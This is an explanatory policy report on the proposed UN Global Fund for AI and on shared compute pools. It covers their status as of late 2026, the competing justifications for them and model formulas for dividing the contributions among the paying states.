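# An international technology transfer fund and shared compute pool for AI: how they would be financed, governed and justified

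## What has been proposed and where it stands

An international technology transfer fund for AI would collect money from the states that lead in the technology and spend it on helping other states build and use AI themselves. Technology transfer means passing on equipment, models, data, know-how and skills so that the recipient can use and adapt them without the giver's help. Two other instruments are discussed alongside the fund. A compute pool is computing capacity that several states or donors supply and eligible users share under common rules. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. A technology-sharing condition is a term in a licence or funding contract that requires a developer to give specified others access to its technology.

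Most of the main proposals include a fund and some form of shared compute. Hardly any would put a duty on developers, and none contains all three. The fund has advanced furthest, but as of December 2026 it is still a proposal.

### Why a few countries have most of the compute

Training a large model takes expensive chips, steady electricity, a lot of data and skilled people. Private investors put data centres where they expect paying customers. *Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building* (UN, 2025), a report by the Secretary-General, states that the return on capital in the poorest countries is often too low for the risk, so investors stay away. Skilled people then have little to work on at home and have reason to leave, which makes the next investment harder to justify.

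*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) puts 75% of the world's most powerful supercomputers in the Global North and less than 1% in Africa. Supercomputer counts are a crude measure of computing power because they miss many of the private data centres where companies train their models, but including those would probably widen the gap. The paper also reports that core AI hardware such as graphics processors often costs African countries 10 to 30 times as much as developed ones, relative to income per head. That figure presumably reflects low incomes more than high prices. The paper also cites a 2025 UN trade and development report in which 100 firms, most of them headquartered in the United States, the European Union or Japan, account for about 40% of the world's business spending on research and development.

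According to UN figures, 59% of member states had no national AI strategy in 2024, including 84% of the least developed countries.

A country can use AI without being able to run the model itself. In a July 2026 session transcribed in the UN's *Bridging AI divides* (2026), Félix Ulloa, the vice-president of El Salvador, gave his country as an example. He said his government had handed out more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets, signed an agreement with Google Cloud for classroom software, and got free use of the American company xAI's system as a tutor for every pupil in state schools. Deals of this kind typically give hosted access, meaning use of a model on the provider's computers. The user does not receive the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and so cannot run or modify the model independently. Much of the argument about technology transfer is about whether hosted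 access is enough.

### Who has proposed what

The UN's version of the fund began with the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The modest aim was to give every region enough capacity to understand what AI can do, adapt models to local needs and join international projects. The group wanted a new fund because it thought the UN's existing ones struggle to raise private money, have little expertise in AI and do not always pay governments directly. It also wanted public and private bodies to pool contributions in kind (goods and services instead of cash) and distribute them partly through a network of training and research centres.

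Later that month the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which member states asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. Because the request covered only voluntary financing, it excluded assessed contributions, which are payments that states owe under an agreed formula.

Guterres responded in July 2025 with the report on financing (A/79/966), which proposes three measures. The first is a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion from governments, philanthropies and possibly companies. The second is a platform where existing funders would compare plans, but which would not distribute money. The third is a mechanism for matching donated goods and services to countries that request them.

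The UN report sorts countries into five tiers to decide which ones the fund should help first. They range from tier 0, "AI nascent", for countries with weak connectivity, unstable power, hardly any structured data and usually no strategy, to tier 4, "AI developers", for countries that train their own large models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and, where appropriate, on tier 1, the countries already running pilot projects. Over two to four years, it would try to raise a first group from tier 0 to what Guterres called a minimum irreducible capacity: some skills, compute, data and reusable models, plus a national strategy and a place in international cooperation.

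A/79/966 proposes only a limited form of shared compute. Companies would offer compute credits or training at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and talent, and a broker would match the offers to countries. Recipients could also use computing resources in several locations "for experimental purposes". This falls far short of a jointly owned machine, and no one would train a leading model on it. The proposal includes no technology-sharing condition, so companies would choose what to give.

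The next proposal comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, which is dated November 2025 and appeared online as a preprint a year later. They want a "controllable and secure" multilateral mechanism for sharing and transferring technology, which would move algorithms, computing power and data towards countries that started late. The World Bank and regional development banks would set up special AI development funds, and public-private pools would help pay for computing centres in developing countries. The plan therefore involves several funds, where the UN has one, and new computing centres as well as donated computing time. It would oblige companies to take safety measures, assess risks, disclose information and undergo audits, but not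 to transfer technology.

Academics and think tanks have also proposed outlines, most of them short. At a UN internet governance meeting in June 2025, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio suggested a "GAVI for AI", a global compute alliance modelled on the vaccine partnership Gavi. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) summarises the discussion, which included OpenAI and the Canadian government. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) comes closer to a draft agreement. One of its annexes, an "AI Infrastructure Access Framework", would combine regional hubs, shared compute and multilingual datasets with a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme.

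Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper for the G7 group of rich democracies, ask the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. Private companies own most of these, so it is hard to see how a government could enforce such a guarantee without putting some duty on the owners. This proposal is therefore the closest of those here to a technology-sharing condition, though a guarantee by governments is still not a term in a developer's licence.

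| Proposal | Fund | Shared compute | Duty on developers to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body, September 2024 | One global fund | Contributions in kind | None |
| UN, July 2025 | Global Fund for AI, voluntary, $1–3 billion to start | Donated credits and computing time, matched to countries | None |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2025 | Special funds at development banks | New computing centres with public and private money | Not among the duties of companies |
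| NYU Center on International Cooperation, January 2026 | Voluntary trust fund or credit scheme | Shared access linked to regional hubs | Not in the access annex |
| Bioni and colleagues, February 2026 | Not part of the guarantee | Guaranteed access | Implied at most |

### The Global Fund for AI in December 2026

There is no public sign that the fund exists or that anyone has paid into it. Guterres submitted his options to the General Assembly for its seventy-ninth session, which ended in September 2025. The Assembly is now in its eighty-first session, and no decision on the fund is publicly known.

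In August 2025 a single General Assembly resolution created two other bodies the advisory body had proposed, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025). These proposals may have fared better than the fund mainly because a panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting cost very little compared with a fund of a billion dollars or more.

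In a keynote in early 2026, Guterres again called for a fund, this time of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. In July, the South Centre, a research and policy organisation of developing countries, was still calling for the "establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026).

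That statement was made for the first session of the Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Guterres named capacity as one of four priorities in his opening speech, along with safety, human rights and transparency. Participants stressed the digital divide and closer cooperation on technology, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Neither Xinhua article mentions the fund.

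The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released their summary on 8 September. They found four areas of emerging agreement. According to the abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one was that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, so "sustained investment" and access to technology are essential. The abstract does not specify who should invest or mention a fund. Some delegates may well have raised a fund at the meeting, as the South Centre did in writing, but it was not among the headline points.

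The Dialogue's mandate may have contributed to this. On capacity gaps, the UN's page for the Dialogue refers to "leveraging existing" UN and multi-stakeholder mechanisms. A government that does not want a new fund can quote that phrase.

Work on capacity continued in the autumn, with no visible progress on funding. The UN held a day of talks on science, policy and capacity in New York on 21 September, as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* announced. In November the scientific panel published a brief on capacity-building. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, that access alone does not ensure a benefit, and that systems still perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. These findings support funding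 data, skills and testing, and somewhat weaken the case for spending most of the money on chips.

The next formal opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). By then the fund will have lost its main advocate, Guterres, who is stepping down after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

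One part of the 2024 and 2025 plans now exists. On 5 July 2026, the day before the Dialogue, research and training centres founded a UN-backed network for AI capacity-building in Geneva. It has members from 19 countries and organisations, according to a Chinese-language notice from Fudan University (2026), *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备*. Centres from China, India and Senegal helped lead the preparations, and centres from Germany, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia were among the signatories. The members plan joint courses and wider use of open computing and open data, but the notice describes no budget for grants.

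Regional funding has moved a little faster. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their "AI 10 Billion" initiative in October, starting with five countries. The Global AI Summit on Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, but the UN warned that several such promises named no clear source of money. The UN also calculated that even if that fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing.

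### What the states want

Developing countries have made the most explicit demands. The G77, their main negotiating bloc at the UN, holds that any governance of AI must come with adequate financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". The South Centre calls for the fund alongside other measures, including that states treat training data as a sovereign resource and share in the gains from its use. Developing countries would then have data to offer in return for support.

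China backs capacity-building under the UN and prefers to offer it in kind. According to Fudan University's account, China's deputy representative, Shen Jian, called at the launch of the Geneva network for better coordination of resources so that countries could together supply more AI "public goods" to the Global South. He did not offer cash there. China also launched its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.

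The European Union came to Geneva to discuss safeguards, fundamental rights and an independent scientific baseline. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026), the account by the EU's diplomatic service, records a wish that AI should leave no one behind and describes Europe's investments in its own "AI factories", which are large public computing centres. It does not mention the fund. The EU's plan for AI investment at home totals €200 billion, many times the amount Guterres asked the whole world for.

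The United States' position is the least clear. According to Mills, it led a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. By the summer of 2026, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described a growing split with Beijing. No American pledge to the Global Fund for AI has come to light, nor has any public statement for or against it.

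## Deciding what the scheme is for

Governments support a technology fund for different reasons. Members of the G77 want to catch up technologically, while the US or Chinese government may care more about markets and allies. One fund could serve both aims for a while, but each aim would require different recipients and different kinds of aid, so the fund's designers have to decide which comes first.

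*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as any effort to support or speed up international access to AI's economic and social gains. It identifies three motives: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical interests of leading states. Benefit sharing can provide the resources for building AI (compute, data, skilled people, training methods), access to finished systems, or money.

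*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, published at Oxford, 2025) defines benefit sharing more narrowly, as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Under this definition, a gift without safeguards would not count as benefit sharing. GovAI's definition leaves safeguards out, so the question of when a donor has the right to impose them remains open.

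Other writers add two more justifications: rich states and companies owe the help as a matter of fairness, and safer AI is a public good, which markets will undersupply.

### Faster growth in poor countries

The growth argument starts from the claim that AI will raise productivity, though economists disagree about how much. The second premise is that rich countries will get more of the gain, or get it sooner, because they have the computers and connections to use AI and because automation may undercut the cheap labour on which many poorer economies compete. The conclusion is that advanced states should pay for outside help if it can change this at a reasonable cost. To show the scale of the need, Dennis and colleagues cite nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty and a UN finding that only 17% of the targets under its development goals are on course for 2030.

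A fund with this purpose should help poor people wherever they live and buy whatever raises their incomes most. It could fairly ask recipients for accounts and evidence of results, but not for their votes at the UN. It should also stop spending on AI once the next dollar would do more good in clinics or roads. This is a problem for an AI fund, because even the first dollar might do more good there.

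The market may already provide much of the access to AI that a fund would aim to provide. Free chat applications work in most countries, and by early 2025 users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone can obtain, hundreds of millions of times. But Dennis and colleagues calculated that a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Moderate use of a leading model through a programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 17% of monthly output per head in Ethiopia. Those prices are nearly two years old and were already falling fast, so the argument for a fund based on cost alone is weakening.

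The case for the fund is stronger for applications that companies have little reason to supply, such as those for small languages or for farmers who cannot pay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that firms may also restrict access to their models to protect trade secrets, which can block useful applications that outsiders would have built. Cheap commercial AI therefore leaves the fund with a narrower task.

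A free model is no use to people without electricity or internet access. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and one regional study, cited by Dennis and colleagues, put access at 47% in towns and 12% in the countryside. The inputs also depend on one another. Chips are no use without engineers, and many engineers emigrate. Only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022.

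*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says policymakers might reasonably want compute to stay in states whose institutions can prevent its misuse or diversion, and that those states tend to be richer. But it argues that some states in the Global South already have this capacity, and that long programmes of technical and financial help could build it in others.

The usual answer is to pay for the basics first. Dennis and colleagues recommend that leading states put more money into digital infrastructure now, because it carries little risk and is useful even if AI falls short of expectations. This is good advice, but a fund that followed it would spend its early years on cables, devices and training, much like an ordinary development bank.

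### Whether cash would do more good

A government can spend $10 million in cash on AI or on something it needs more, but it can spend $10 million in cloud credits only on cloud services. Dennis and colleagues accept that recipients may therefore prefer money to goods or services of the same price. If the aim is growth, this is a serious objection to technology transfer.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, a philosophical paper by Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), offers three replies. First, technologies such as steam power and electricity have shaped what whole countries could achieve, so access to the next one may matter more than its price suggests. Second, technology can avoid some of the conditions and distortions that come with foreign aid, as mobile phones did in poor countries. Third, large cash transfers are not happening, so people who can help by other means have more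 reason to do so.

The last reply may persuade a company to give away its software. It is a much weaker argument for an international fund, because the money would come largely from governments that already fall short on aid. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

A better argument for giving technology instead of cash is based on cost and availability. Copying a model's weights costs the owner very little, apart from any lost sales, so the gift can be worth far more to the recipient than to the giver. Cash cannot buy weights that a company refuses to sell or chips that export controls keep out of a country. A small state also has little reason to pay on its own for a dataset in a language that its neighbours also speak. In other cases cash is probably better, although there is disagreement over who should receive it. Sending it through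 a government invites political interference, while paying citizens directly lets outsiders decide how to distribute money inside someone else's country.

### Technological self-determination

A country could grow quickly and still have no control over the systems it relies on. El Salvador's pupils, for example, may learn a great deal from xAI's tutor, but only as long as the company provides it.

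Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its people's values, needs and interests, without undue outside control. The case for funding it is that competence with AI may become a large part of national power, and a handful of countries do most of the advanced development. Other countries may therefore end up running critical services on systems that foreigners can alter, reprice or switch off.

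If the scheme is meant to help countries participate in AI development, hosted access does little, and a later share of the profits is not much better. GovAI's summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* notes that money may not address concerns about participation. Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes a related case within economies, arguing for giving people skills and standing as economic participants at the start instead of sending them money after others have received the gains.

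The fund would have to supply compute, weights, data and training, and would achieve the most in states that already have some engineers, or in regional groups that can pool them. It should provide enough for recipients to carry on after the donor leaves. Full independence is unrealistic for nearly every state. Chip manufacturing takes so much capital and experience that Dennis and colleagues think it may be viable only where advanced manufacturing already exists. A more realistic goal is to be able to change suppliers and keep essential services running.

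Badly designed help could make dependence worse. A recipient that plans around promised computing time may be more vulnerable than before if the donor breaks the promise. Donors may also forbid competing models or require the use of one company's cloud. Similarly, under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which supported climate projects in developing countries, restrictive intellectual-property clauses made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology.

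Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are more suspicious still, arguing in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that "sharing" may mirror dependency. They point to global health, where developing countries supply genetic resources but usually miss out on the pandemic products that come from research on those resources.

Bioni and colleagues propose joint governance of infrastructure, binding access rights and continuity clauses, and they prefer small models that need less compute. A continuity clause protects a recipient only to the extent that the recipient can enforce it, and it has little power to do so against a large state. Weights on the recipient's own machines are safer because nobody can recall them. A country without help from the fund will still buy from foreign suppliers, and will bargain with them alone. The dependence objection is therefore strong against gifts that a donor can revoke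 but fairly weak against equipment, weights and skills.

### Fairness and compensation

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no direct part in making it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that such a duty would bind. They give five arguments:

1. People have rights to food, health and education. Where technology is the only way to secure these rights, or the best feasible one, whoever controls it may have to help if the people's own state cannot.
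2. Anyone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it.
3. Place of birth largely decides how people live. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody deserves this, so the fortunate should help to even it out.
4. Developers draw on centuries of shared knowledge and on the present work of teachers, miners, taxpayers and people who produce data. Contributors to a joint effort should get something back.
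5. The world economy runs on enforced rules that keep many people poor. Those who gain from the rules, or have the power to help, should do something about the result.

The argument from rights requires only that everyone's basic needs be met, while the argument from birth has no such limit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for most of those needs.

Critics of the second argument reply that frontier AI is so expensive to build that sharing its benefits is not a small sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with the gain, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks the absolute cost matters. But the objection has little force against a fund of the size Guterres proposed, with the cost spread across the rich states.

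The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged the fourth argument's premise, holding that passively receiving a benefit does not create a debt. The reply, that AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell the product, is convincing. It is harder to show that every farmer and small child has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that because nobody can trace individual contributions, the practical course is to benefit everyone. That is sensible, but it turns a debt to particular people into something closer to general redistribution.

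Compensation in the strict sense would go to those who are owed it. *The Principle of Shared Utilization of Benefits* takes a rule from genetic resources, under which those who supply the material share in what others gain from it, and applies it to AI, where the Global South risks supplying data without a fair return. Under this rule, the suppliers would be paid whether or not they are poor, and cash would usually be the most suitable form of payment. Conditions on how they spend it would be inappropriate because the money is owed to them.

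Harm can also create a debt. Bioni and colleagues want the G7 to redress the uneven distribution of AI's harms, particularly exclusion and discrimination. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) adds disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work, and says these harms are poorly documented. It proposes that developing countries lead a review of AI systems' harms and benefits after deployment. Any serious claim for damages would first need a review of this kind.

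None of this determines how much is owed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone is due something significant, that inventors may keep more than others, and that the amount depends on need, contribution, past injustice and what other parties are doing. They also say that a duty to share technology's benefits could be met through free access, affordable products or a share of the profits, so a fund is only one option. If states finance the fund, a further difficulty is that taxpayers would be paying a debt incurred mainly by companies, which took most of the data.

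### Safer AI as a global public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A company that makes its systems safer pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so it spends too little on safety. States are also tempted to let others pay, and the remedy is to fund safety collectively.

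This argument supports a technology fund less than its backers might hope. A lower risk of an AI disaster is a public good, but access to a powerful model is what economists would call a club good, like a satellite network, because the owner can refuse it. The argument justifies spending on model testing, safety research, cyber-defence and the early detection of dangerous pathogens. Dennis and colleagues mention the precedent of the United States sharing space surveillance data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Money spent for this reason should go wherever it reduces shared risk the most, which need not be a poor country.

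It may be hard to share safety work without also sharing capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work also makes systems more capable, and some requires capable systems to carry out. They also raise the possibility that a few great powers could gain so much from safety that they would pay for it even if nobody else did. If so, the free-rider problem is smaller than it looks and a worldwide fund is less necessary, though powers that act alone may also intensify the race between them.

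### Winning states over to common rules

Some dangers from AI cross borders, such as cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. All states would gain if everyone followed common safety rules, but each may do better by staying out of the agreement while the others comply. If access to AI's benefits depends on joining, states have more reason to join. The nuclear non-proliferation bargain and the "Chips for Peace" proposal follow the same logic.

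Justen (2024) develops the idea from the US government's standpoint in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, with the Marshall Plan as a precedent. Sharing benefits might bring states into a coalition on safe AI, or protect an American lead long enough to allow more safety work. Money would go to states that can affect the outcome, such as Taiwan, which supplies critical inputs. A country with no data centres and an unstable power grid would get little because it doesn't have much to concede.

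How much such a scheme can achieve depends on whether it shares benefits or power. In Justen's terms, power sharing changes the relative power of giver and receiver, while benefit sharing leaves it roughly unchanged. Monitored access to a model, which the provider can cut off, is a form of benefit sharing, while handing over model weights or granting a veto over the development of the most advanced systems is power sharing. The line is blurry, since a large enough payment that the giver cannot take back also shifts power.

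A state might accept reporting rules in return for cheaper access, but it is unlikely to abandon its own advanced AI programme for that. Justen gives the example of China, which would worry that the United States could later break the agreement, keep full control of the technology and leave China with nothing in return for stopping. Benefits alone will probably secure only modest commitments, and leading states will resist giving away power for the same reason that others want it. Phased steps, outside verification and money in escrow could make promises more credible. Justen doubts that these measures would still work once a state's AI had put it so far ahead that it could break its word with little consequence.

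Another option is to offer countries a role in AI governance, which Dennis and colleagues call "sharing governance". They cite a UN finding that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Inviting countries to attend meetings requires giving up almost nothing, but granting them real decision rights would count as power sharing.

Payment for cooperation can also backfire. A government might speed up its AI programme so that it can be paid to slow down. In some models of AI competition, a lagging state may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of if it receives technology that narrows the gap. A leading state could restrict existing trade and then offer to lift the restriction as a "benefit". Wiaterek and Snoeij expect rivalry between the United States and China to shape who gets what, and developing countries to come under pressure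 to choose a side. These risks are smaller if donors give money or narrow applications, for instance in health care, rather than general-purpose capability.

### How the purpose changes the design

Taken strictly, each purpose calls for a different fund.

| Purpose | Who should receive | What to share | How much | Which conditions are proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | The poorest people | Connections, useful applications or cash | Until other aid does more good | Accounts and evidence of results |
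| Self-determination | States or regional groups with some skills to build on | Compute, weights, data, training | Enough to carry on without the donor | Very few |
| Fairness | Everyone, the worst-off first | Anything of real material use | Disputed | Those that protect other people from harm |
| Compensation | Suppliers of data and labour, and people harmed | Usually cash | The value supplied or the damage done | None on how recipients spend it |
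| Safer AI | Wherever spending cuts shared risk most | Testing, research, defensive tools | Until further safety costs more than it is worth | Safety and security rules |
| Common rules | States whose cooperation matters | Money or revocable access, sometimes power | The price of agreement | Compliance with the rules |

The proposed Global Fund for AI comes closest to the growth and fairness rows. It would begin with the least prepared countries, and the minimum support it promises would leave them far from independent. It would therefore also be a poor way to influence the states most likely to build dangerous systems. However, contributions would be voluntary, and some donors may give for strategic reasons and expect a say in which countries benefit.

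The purposes clash most directly over the conditions placed on recipients. Monitoring shared compute could reveal that a recipient was training a dangerous model, but it would also let foreigners watch how the recipient uses its allocation. Dennis and colleagues recognise that this threatens the self-determination that sharing is supposed to promote. The Oxford framework has the same tension, because it aims both to transfer technology and to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

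Separate budgets would ease the conflict. GovAI expects a comprehensive scheme to combine several approaches, with different actors running different parts. A UN fund could pay for connections, training and open datasets without political conditions, while leading states separately negotiated conditional access to stronger models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a public AI infrastructure that would suit the UN's part. It would offer compute credits, multilingual datasets and modest open models for countries to adapt to health, farming and schools, and its first hub might be in India. Even for this infrastructure, the initiative wants standards for safety and consent from the start.

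## Dividing the bill among the paying states

Governments that finance a fund together must decide how much to raise, which states will pay, whether payment is compulsory, and what formula to use for splitting the bill. Ministers are unlikely to accept a formula before they know the total, and states can ignore the formula if payment is voluntary.

### The total

The UN report does not derive its range of $1 billion to $3 billion from a cost per country. Guterres asked for the top figure in a speech in New Delhi (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026) and, according to UN India, said it was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of any company with annual revenue above $300 billion, and there are a few. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute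 clusters this year, or about $3 billion every 39 hours.

These comparisons show that the sum is affordable, but not that it is enough. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Split evenly among them, $3 billion would give each about $33 million, or $11 million a year for three years. If the fund started with 20 countries, each would get $150 million, which might be enough, depending on its needs.

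Voluntary donors have so far committed much less than the UN fund would need. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) lists the recent commitments. One is Current AI, which governments, philanthropies and companies launched in Paris in 2025 to pay for open datasets and tools. It started with $400 million, and the UN fund would need seven and a half times as much.

Velasco and colleagues also compared nine existing funds, mostly in health and climate. They recommend that donors top up an AI fund every three to five years and that the fund keep a year's spending in reserve. They call these lessons hypotheses because nobody has tried them on AI. A fund that raised $3 billion in total to cover three years, and kept a year's spending in reserve at the end, could pay out only $750 million a year. For simplicity, the calculations below leave out the reserve and use $1 billion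 a year for three years.

### Who counts as an advanced state

An advanced state here means one that has to pay because it leads in AI. Negotiators could identify these states by national income, by the compute on their territory or by the developers based there. The United States qualifies on all three measures, but few other states do. Norway is rich but trains no leading models. India has developers and a growing number of data centres, but its income per head would make it a recipient in most funds. The United Arab Emirates has money and data centres, though foreign companies use much of the computing power there.

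The UN's five tiers don't settle the matter, because they attach no duty to pay, even to the AI developers in tier 4.

China's share is the hardest to set. It has the world's second-largest economy and second-largest stock of AI compute, but it regards itself as a developing country, negotiates alongside the G77 and has an income per head close to the world average. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose report comes from a China-based organisation, want responsibilities to vary with a country's level of development, technological capacity and experience of governance. Their report applies this principle to duties in AI governance and does not propose a rule for financial contributions. If the principle were extended to contributions, China's technological capacity would make it a payer, but its level of development would give it an argument for paying less.

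China's share of the UN's regular budget rose by 4.75 percentage points to 20.004% for 2025 to 2027 (The Japan Times, 2024), just behind the United States' 22%. But these dues cover the running costs of an organisation in which China has a veto, and paying them does not commit China to financing other countries' development as a rich state.

Climate negotiators got around a similar problem in Baku in 2024. Developed countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year, and the agreement encouraged developing countries to contribute without giving up that status. An AI fund could likewise name China as a contributor and leave open whether it is a developed country. But the US Congress would be very unlikely to accept a compulsory payment while China's stayed optional, so this approach probably works only if every contribution is voluntary.

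A sharp cut-off between paying and receiving is a bad idea, whatever the test. A state just above the line would go from receiving grants to owing money, so it would have a strong reason to dispute the statistics. A middle group that neither pays nor receives would avoid this, and might include countries such as India and Brazil.

### Assessed or voluntary payment

In the Global Digital Compact, UN members asked only for voluntary funding options, so assessed contributions would need a new decision by the General Assembly or a separate treaty. The UN Charter already obliges members to pay the share of the UN's own budget that the Assembly sets, and a member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly.

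UN members still pay late or not at all. Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025) identifies the United States as both the largest contributor and the largest defaulter. A legal duty to pay may make a debt more embarrassing and easier to count, but the UN has no way to collect from a large state that refuses.

Voluntary payment can start with a few willing donors. Its main weakness is free-riding, which is worse when it is unclear who should pay. According to TRT World's *AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few billionaires'* (2026), Guterres directed his $3 billion appeal at technology tycoons, while the plan he had sent to the General Assembly relied mainly on governments and philanthropies. Governments and companies can now each wait for the other to pay.

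An indicative scale is a compromise between the two systems. The fund publishes each state's fair share, and the state decides whether to pay it. The UN Environment Programme has used such a scale since the early 2000s. An indicative scale is probably the most that the present mandate allows, and it lets a parliament compare what neighbouring states have paid with their suggested shares.

### The formula

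Most contribution formulas, binding or indicative, have the same form:

share = own weight ÷ sum of all payers' weights

Each payer's bill is its share multiplied by the total. The arithmetic is trivial, and all the politics lies in choosing the weights.

The most obvious way to divide the bill is by the UN scale of assessments, which the General Assembly revises every three years. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets it for 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts from gross national income, averaged over three and six years, with an allowance for debt. Countries whose income per head is below the world average get a discount. If a country is 50% below the average, the UN takes 80% of that gap, or 40%, off its income before working out its share. No state pays more than 22% or less than 0.001% of the total, and no least developed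 country pays more than 0.01%. Other members make up what the discounts and ceilings remove.

Other bodies use the scale to avoid arguing over how to split their costs. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) uses it to divide its core budget, and the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund uses it to set the shares of the developed countries that pay for ozone protection.

Suppose the payers are the United States, China, the 27 members of the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Their UN rates add up to 77.493. The American rate is 22, so the American share is 22 ÷ 77.493, or 28.4%, which is $852 million of the $3 billion. The table shows the results for each payer using UN rates and two other weights. The GDP column uses rounded International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025.

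| Payer | UN rate (%) | Bill by UN scale | GDP ($ trillion) | Bill by GDP | AI compute (% of world) | Bill by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000 | $852m (28%) | 30.6 | $1,129m (38%) | 72 | $2,400m (80%) |
| EU members | 22.219 | $860m (29%) | 21.1 | $779m (26%) | 4 | $133m (4%) |
| China | 20.004 | $774m (26%) | 19.4 | $716m (24%) | 10 | $333m (11%) |
| Japan | 6.930 | $268m (9%) | 4.3 | $159m (5%) | 2 | $67m (2%) |
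| United Kingdom | 3.991 | $155m (5%) | 4.0 | $148m (5%) | 1 | $33m (1%) |
| South Korea | 2.349 | $91m (3%) | 1.9 | $70m (2%) | 1 | $33m (1%) |
| All payers | 77.493 | $3,000m | 81.3 | $3,000m | 90 | $3,000m |

Moving from the UN scale to GDP raises the American bill by about a third, mainly because the 22% ceiling no longer applies. China's bill falls slightly, and Japan's falls by about 40% because the UN's averages include years when the yen was much stronger.

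Compared with the UN scale, weighting by compute nearly triples the American bill, cuts China's by more than half and cuts the EU's by about 85%. European governments might therefore favour this formula.

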